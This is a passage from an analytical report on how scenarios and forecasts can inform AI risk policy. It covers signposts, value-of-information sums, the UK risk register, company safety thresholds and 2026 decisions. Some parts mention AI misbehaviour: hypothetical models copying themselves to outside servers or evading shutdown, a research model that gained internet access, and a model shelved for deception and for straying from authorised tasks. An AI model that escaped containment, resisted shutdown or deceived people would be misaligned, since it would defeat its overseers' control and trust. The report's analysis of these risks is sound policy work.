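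Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much learning whether it happened would change their view of the extinction risk. An event that would change their view a lot but almost certainly won't happen gets a low score. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would occur about 2.5% of the time.

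A question can be nine times as informative as another and still not be very informative. The best question scored only 6.3% of the maximum possible, the second best 3.6%, and the most informative of the popular questions 0.3%. The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response. Such an event would be strong evidence of danger, but it would come too late to be much use as a warning.

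The scores also depend on eight people's very quick forecasts of what they would conclude. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether forecasters really change their minds as the questions start to resolve in 2030. The method also required more than 20 interviews, so they recommend making interviews shorter and taking only one or two questions from each.

People who disagree about AI risk may need different signposts. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, people who were worried about AI mostly wanted to know how alignment research would turn out. Sceptics were more interested in new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to matter much to the disagreement. A minister who tracks only benchmark scores might therefore be unable to resolve a disagreement between advisers.

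### Turning Take-Off into questions

In 2026, Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus published integrated strategic forecasting, a full five-step procedure for combining scenarios and forecasts. The British scenarios are a good test case because the Government Office for Science tells departments to ask what they would measure to tell which scenario was unfolding.

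The first step is to agree on the issue, the deadline and who will use the results. Here, the issue might be whether to expand the AI response unit before 2029, when AI overtakes experts in the "Take-Off" scenario.

The second step is to develop the scenarios and break them down into questions. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) defines a driver as something that directly influences the issue, a sub-driver as a narrower part of a driver, and a signal as a statistic or event that shows which way it is heading. One driver in "Take-Off" is AI that automates AI research. A sub-driver is how much AI speeds up work at the leading companies, and a signal is METR's estimate of that speedup, which Lifland and colleagues calculated at about 1.7 times for Anthropic in November 2026.

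A hypothetical question could be: "Before 1 January 2028, will METR publish an estimate that AI is making progress at any developer at least three times as fast as it would be without AI?" The question also needs a rule for what happens if companies stop giving METR their data, because the answer would then be "no" even during a takeoff. The question writer could cancel the question or let a government institute make the estimate.

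Other parts of the scenario could produce questions like these, which are also invented:

| Driver in "Take-Off" | Signal | Question, to resolve by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers restrict access to their best systems | Delay before public release | Will a leading American developer confirm that it has withheld its most capable model from the public for six months? |
| The US government takes control of AI development | Formal agreements with companies | Will two leading developers join a partnership that gives the government a veto over releases? |
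| AI systems resist human control | Confirmed escape attempts | Will Britain's AI Security Institute report that a model copied itself to an outside server without instructions to do so? |

Agachi and colleagues recommend choosing questions by their value of information, or how much the answers would help. Many details in "Take-Off" would make poor signposts because they also appear in other scenarios. For example, AI writes nearly all code even in "Slow Burn", and unemployment also reaches recession levels in "Transformation Economy".

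An escape attempt would not clearly point to "Take-Off" either, because rogue systems also evade shutdown in "Open Frontier". This hardly matters to the minister, who would need the unit in both scenarios. It is more important for a signpost to distinguish futures that call for different decisions than to distinguish scenarios.

In the third step, planners arrange the questions on a map under their drivers and decide which come first. In the fourth, they put the forecasts and the reasons for them back into the scenarios, and reconsider the scenarios if an answer surprises them. For example, if AI tripled the speed of research but repeated tests found no sign of the hidden goals described in "Take-Off", the planners might write a version with fast progress and good security. The fifth step is to brief policymakers, ideally when they are about to make plans or budgets, and then start the process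 again.

The procedure leaves a lot to judgement, especially when planners combine the answers, and CSET's project shows how much that judgement can matter. The procedure would also suffer from forecasters' weaknesses on AI. According to Alexander, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Anyone using such a solution as a signpost of rapid progress would have had little warning before November.

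AI forecasters could at least make the work cheaper. Alexander points out that ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast but not for machines. At least one company already does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which several language models forecast AI catastrophes in near real time. A department could track its own signposts the same way.

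### What a signpost is worth

The value of information can also be measured in money, as the expected loss that someone avoids by learning something before they choose. In the earlier table of losses, the minister could wait, make core preparations or prepare fully. If the probability of rapid progress is 23%, core preparation has the lowest expected loss, at 5 + 95 × 0.23 = £26.85 billion.

Suppose the minister can start with core preparation and add the rest later. A signpost would appear 80% of the time under rapid progress and 20% of the time under slow progress. Its overall chance of appearing is:

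0.8 × 0.23 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.184 + 0.154 = 0.338

If it appears, the probability of rapid progress rises to 0.184/0.338, or about 54%. If it does not, the probability falls to about 7%.

| Signpost | Chance | Probability of rapid progress | Best plan | Expected loss (£ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears | 33.8% | 54.4% | Full preparation | 35.4 |
| Does not appear | 66.2% | 6.9% | Core preparation | 11.6 |

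The expected loss with the signpost is 0.338 × 35.4 + 0.662 × 11.6, or about £19.7 billion. The signpost is therefore worth about £7.2 billion, even though it is wrong a fifth of the time.

This assumes that full preparation works just as well when it starts after the signpost appears. In the table of losses, full preparation limits the loss from rapid progress to £40 billion. If starting late raised that loss above about £79 billion, the minister would do better to stay with core preparation whether or not the signpost appeared, so the signpost would have no value. This is a strong reason to forecast signposts as well as watch for them, because the forecast probability of a signpost may rise while there is still time to hire a technical team.

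A signpost can also be informative without changing the decision. Suppose it appeared 50% of the time under rapid progress and 40% under slow progress. Seeing it would raise the probability of rapid progress from 23% to 27%, and not seeing it would lower the probability to 20%. Core preparation is the best plan at both probabilities, so the minister would gain nothing from the signpost. McCaslin and colleagues would still give such a question some credit, because they measure changes in beliefs, not decisions.

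The 80% and 20% estimates are the weakest part of the calculation, because there are no earlier AI takeoffs to check them against. If the signpost appeared 40% rather than 20% of the time under slow progress, its value would fall from £7.2 billion to about £3.3 billion.

### What does "23%" mean?

The 23% in this calculation comes from the expert panel LEAP and may not be a probability of rapid progress. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. On average, experts gave 23% to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

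According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the experts were really forecasting the panel's votes on which scenario would be "best matching" at the end of 2030. Suppose one expert sees a 23% chance that everyone on the panel will choose "rapid". Another is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Both would answer 23%, even though they disagree about how likely rapid progress is.

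The answers do limit the chance that "rapid" wins a three-way vote. Winning takes more than a third of the panel, so if the expected share for "rapid" is 23%, its chance of winning must be below 3 × 23%, or 69%. It could be as low as zero. The minister's best plan changes from core to full preparation at about 29%, which is within this range, so the survey does not show which plan is better.

According to an update to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute later corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". One panelist admitted in an online discussion that they had also misread the question.

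Critics also complained that even the slow scenario described very capable AI and that the survey offered no option for anything less. A defender replied that experts who expected weaker AI would pick "slow" as the "best matching" scenario, and that they could have given much lower answers elsewhere in the survey. Both are reasonable points, but finding out how much the choice of scenarios affected the answers would require asking the question with different options.

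Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks because it takes so long to learn who was right and good short-term proxies are hard to find. LEAP asked about a future panel's votes so that a broad question would at least have an answer. The average forecast still doesn't show how much experts disagree or how uncertain each one is. Across LEAP's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

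### When has a scenario happened?

Even with a perfectly worded survey, forecasters would struggle to put a probability on a detailed scenario. The chance that every detail of "Take-Off" comes true is practically zero, so they need a rule for deciding what is close enough to count. Such a rule is harder to write for the British scenarios because the future could combine parts of several, or move from one to another.

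One possible rule is to choose the scenario whose scores are closest to what happens. Suppose that in 2030 AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but everything else is as in "Transformation Economy":

| Uncertainty | Invented 2030 | Take-Off | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Distribution and access | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Security | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Adoption | 5 | 4 | 5 |
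| Labour displacement | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total difference from 2030 | | 6 | 2 |

By this rule, "Transformation Economy" has happened, although AI is as capable as in "Take-Off". Someone who looked only at capability would say that "Take-Off" has happened. The probability of "Take-Off" would also depend on which other scenarios were in the set, because adding a similar one would lower it.

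It is usually safer to give probabilities to only one or two measurable features of a scenario, such as whether AI outperforms experts by a stated date, and not to the rest. The minister's calculation requires only the probability of rapid progress, but the rest of the scenario can still help officials find weaknesses in the unit.

### Forecasts inside games, and the missing trial

Scenarios and forecasts can also be combined in games. A RAND paper published in April 2026 covers how forecasting can strengthen decisions, learning and strategic assessment when American defence organisations run games, according to Society Speaks' *Integrating Forecasting with Gaming* (2026).

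For example, before players in a game about an escaped AI model ask a foreign cloud company to cooperate, they could each write down the chance that it will. Comparing their answers would reveal disagreements that are hard to see when a group just agrees on a recommendation. But a game's outcome can't show whose forecast was right about the real world.

None of this work shows that combining the methods helps. CSET tested forecasts of statistics, and McCaslin and colleagues measured how informative people expected questions to be. The Good Judgment Project's training course combined the two methods, so we can't tell how much the scenario half contributed. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* concludes that there is too little research or experience to know whether forecasting can be built into the policy process at all.

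A trial of combining the two would not be very difficult. In its AI crisis exercises, RAND could randomly give some groups only the scenario and others the scenario with forecasts of its main signposts. Judges who did not know which groups had the forecasts could then rate the plans. This would show whether the forecasts changed the plans, but not whether the plans would work in a real crisis.

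## Do AI companies and governments act on either method?

Officials have read AI forecasts and taken part in scenario workshops, but it is hard to find a specific AI policy that changed as a result. Test results, an incident and worries about competitors seem to have prompted AI companies' main safety decisions of 2026. Scenarios influenced these decisions indirectly, by helping companies choose what to test for.

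An official might read a forecast, cite it, change a plan because of it, or get a better outcome from the new plan. Each step is harder to prove than the one before, and most public evidence is about people reading and discussing forecasts.

Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario *AI 2027*. Asked whether the United States could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause. The scenario had reached the top of the American government, but Vance may have held this view of China before reading it.

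In September 2025 about 80 people, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that some participants warned against basing policy on any single arrival date for AGI. Several said experts' forecast dates kept getting earlier, and many preferred "no-regrets" steps, which would be worthwhile whenever AGI arrived. Forecasts therefore made the discussion more urgent but did not determine what anyone proposed. Four months later, the federation wrote that the government still had no robust contingency plans for more dangerous future systems.

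Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day scenario exercise in spring 2025. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to act immediately, but it calls its findings preliminary, and its recommendations have not yet become policy.

### British departments and the AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science reports that officials have used its AI scenarios "widely across government". Its one detailed example comes from the Department of Health and Social Care.

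The department's officials assumed that AI would become highly capable, because they thought the important question was how Britain would use it. They kept three of the five scenarios ("Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off") and extended each further into the future. They then examined how each would affect patients, staff and the care system, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and other experts about whether the scenarios were credible.

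The aim was to test current strategies and find actions that would work in several futures. But the case study doesn't identify any strategy that failed the test or any action that the department adopted. The officials used the interviews to improve the scenarios. They may also have changed plans without announcing it, but the published evidence doesn't show this.

The department also made an implicit forecast by leaving out both slow scenarios. A health service that trained fewer radiologists because it expected very capable AI would probably fare worst under "Slow Burn", which the department did not test.

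### AI and the national risk register

A British minister considering a response unit would probably start with the National Security Risk Assessment. The assessment is classified, but the UK government publishes a version of it, most recently the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). The register already combines scenarios with forecasts. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes, and place its likelihood in one of five bands.

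According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials assess malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, over two years and all other risks over five. The two-year limit cited earlier from Mengesha and colleagues therefore applies only to malicious risks.

An escaped AI model could fall into either group. In the invented forecast from earlier, the chance of a very damaging AI incident by the end of 2029 was 6%, or about 2% a year. That is about 4% over two years, which falls in the 1–5% band, and about 10% over five years, which falls in the 5–25% band alongside a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. The incident's likelihood rating would therefore depend on whether officials thought a malicious person was behind it.

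Mengesha and colleagues also describe a minimum likelihood of once in 100,000 years. The guide's lowest band covers everything below 0.2%, so any such minimum may apply only to the classified assessment. It would exclude very few AI risks. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is above that minimum.

A bigger obstacle is that the UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually does damage, like climate change. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of these separately. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. The July edition kept it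 in that category.

The category affects who has to prepare. Each risk in the assessment has a lead department, which must ensure that response and recovery plans exist. Departments must also show how chronic risks could worsen sudden emergencies, so the department responsible for cyberattacks must consider criminals who use AI. It is much less clear who would be responsible for a model that copied itself without criminal help.

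Officials change the register, often after something has gone wrong. They added "digital resilience failure" after the global IT outage of July 2024, and added cyberattacks on water infrastructure after reports of such attacks. After COVID-19, they widened their influenza-based pandemic scenario to cover all five routes of transmission, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). If they treat AI the same way, they might add a separate entry for escaped models only after one has caused serious damage.

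### Tripwires that need no date

The capability thresholds in AI companies' if-then commitments come from threat scenarios. A company might start with a scenario in which a person without scientific training uses AI to make a known pathogen. The company works out which steps the AI would have to help with, tests whether its models can do this, and commits to stronger safeguards if they can. Mengesha and colleagues compare these tests to tripwires. The safeguards depend on what a model can do, whether or not the company has released it.

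Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests for such thresholds would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance.

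If a safeguard takes time to build, the company still needs a forecast of how fast AI will improve. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 80 hours, and the safeguard takes a year to build. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in that year, so the company must start work when the horizon reaches 10 hours. If they double every seven months, it can wait until the horizon reaches about 24 hours. This forecast is much easier to check than a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

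Outsiders also have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed a threshold, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and companies' published thresholds differ substantially. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents give governments their own kind of trigger. The European Union's requirement has applied since August 2026 and California's since January. But both rely on someone in government being able to trace and contain the problem once a report arrives, which the minister's unit would do.

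### What companies did in 2026

Three decisions show what companies respond to:

| Decision | Stated condition or cause | Apparent basis |
|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic drops its commitment to pause unilaterally | Any slowdown now depends on verifiable measures by rivals | Expectations about competitors |
| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short in alignment tests | Test results |
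| 20 September to 1 October: OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | An incident |

*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several changes OpenAI made after the pause. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access, uses its strongest models to keep testing the containment, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

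Scenario planners could have recommended most of these measures beforehand. *AI 2027* describes a model that might be able to escape, and RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise is about uncontrolled AI agents. Earlier planning may have helped OpenAI respond, but the company cut off live internet access only after a model had got online.

OpenAI now also uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Safety cases could give both methods a regular role in the company's decisions, because staff would need scenarios to list the ways a model might cause harm and probabilities to argue that the remaining risk was acceptable.

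OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of tests changing a plan. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had intended to release the model in October. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Scenarios probably deserve some credit, because people described deceptive AI long before anyone could measure it, and those descriptions presumably influenced what companies test for.

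Anthropic's decision is harder to assess because it depends on what other companies would do. If they would continue regardless, a company that paused alone would lose its lead without making the world much safer. That is plausible, but forecasters could examine it more directly by estimating how likely a second leading company would be to slow down if the first stopped for three months, and how likely if the first did not stop.

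In November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. OpenAI's 11-day pause shows that a company can stop some work without waiting for its rivals to do the same, but it provides less evidence about whether a company could sustain a six-month pause.

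### Why forecasts and scenarios go unused

Forecasters often answer questions that officials didn't ask. At a conference in June 2026, reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute said researchers tend to start with the academic literature but should start with policymakers' questions. Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official, measures success in a disaster by how much harm was avoided, for example if 4,000 people died instead of 100,000. By that standard, the minister needs a conditional forecast of the damage with and without the response unit.

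Many forecasts also come at the wrong time. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, needed two updates before the end of the year. Four leading companies released major models within 25 days that November and December. A forecast that arrives after the annual budget is set might not be used for another year, and by then it could be out of date.

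Giving a number also exposes a forecaster to more blame than using a vague phrase such as "a distinct possibility". Tetlock told the Harvard audience that high-status experts have little reason to make numeric forecasts, because "the best they can do is tie". A famous expert gains little by beating an unknown volunteer and can lose their reputation by doing worse.

Ministers have a similar problem. In the earlier example, the response unit was worth its cost if the chance of an incident was above 2.5%. A minister who funds it at a 3% chance has made a good decision, but there is a 97% chance that no incident will happen and the money will look wasted. The political calendar makes this worse. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a member of a House of Lords committee complained that British risk planning had rarely looked beyond two years, "let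 alone a parliamentary term".

Scenarios don't attract this kind of blame because they commit nobody to anything. The Government Office for Science's set opens with "This is not a statement of policy". Officials can attend a workshop, agree that all five scenarios are worrying, and leave their plans unchanged. Mengesha and colleagues argue that AI scenarios stay underused because nobody turns them into a list of what a government must be able to do. A workshop would be harder to ignore if it ended with a specific task, a department responsible for it and a deadline.

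Sarma and colleagues made eight recommendations in March 2026. Three are about using forecasts: the two described earlier, on plausible scenarios and conditional forecasts, and a third that planners set triggers for reconsidering their plans. The other five would improve the evidence through a wider range of methods, independent checks of influential forecasting models, testing outside AI companies, faster monitoring, and better records of how much AI research AI systems are doing.

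One proposed trigger is AI completing, without human help, software projects that take several weeks. Another is AI largely automating more than half of AI research. These triggers are more definite than a scenario, but they would only require planners to revise their longer timelines. The minister would still need to decide beforehand what to do in response, such as hiring the unit's technical team.

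The trigger about AI research also depends on information that only the companies have, and Sarma and colleagues expect each company to be reluctant to share it unless its rivals do. METR's 11-week review of Anthropic provided some of this information, but only for one company. Sarma and colleagues also concede that many of the investments they recommend would not be ready in time if the shortest timelines are right. They add that planners rarely use forecasts unless senior officials direct them to. Interviewees said much the same about the neglected intelligence prediction market.

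### Forecasts that change what happens

Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip kept doubling, and the industry made this a target. Companies believed they would fall behind if they did not keep pace, and Moore later called his observation "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues think AI forecasts could work the same way. Predictions of rapid progress attract money and talent, which may speed up progress, while predictions of slow progress may discourage investment or make governments complacent.

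This makes some of the evidence for fast progress less independent than it looks. Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as a fairly robust sign that industry expects advanced AI soon. But if investors are partly reacting to forecasts, citing their investment as support for those forecasts counts the same opinion twice.

A forecast can also be accurate because people reacted to it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an all-out race between the United States and China if nobody forecasts one, and each percentage point in a published forecast adds half a point because both governments prepare for the other to speed up. A forecaster who publishes 10% raises the true chance to 15%, and so turns out to be too low. The only forecast that is still right after publication is 20%:

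10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20

A warning can have the opposite effect. Suppose the chance that a model escapes is 30% if nobody forecasts it, and each point in a published forecast removes half a point because companies improve their security. The only accurate forecast is again 20%:

30 − 0.5 × 20 = 20

Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but publishing the race forecast doubled the risk and publishing the escape forecast cut it by a third. A Brier score measures how accurate a forecast is, not how publishing it changes the risk.

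*AI 2027* describes a race that goes badly, which could persuade officials either to cooperate with China or to make sure that America wins. It is unclear which effect such stories have. Vance's answer about pausing fits the second reaction, though it is only one remark. A story about a race can also mislead by making the two sides look too similar. Participants at the Capitol meeting pointed out that China emphasised spreading AI through existing industries more, while American companies often emphasised breakthroughs.

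Nobody seems to have measured whether stories like *AI 2027* change which policies officials support. That story has two endings, so researchers could randomly give officials either the race ending or the slowdown ending, then ask each group whether it would support a pause, an agreement with China or faster American development.
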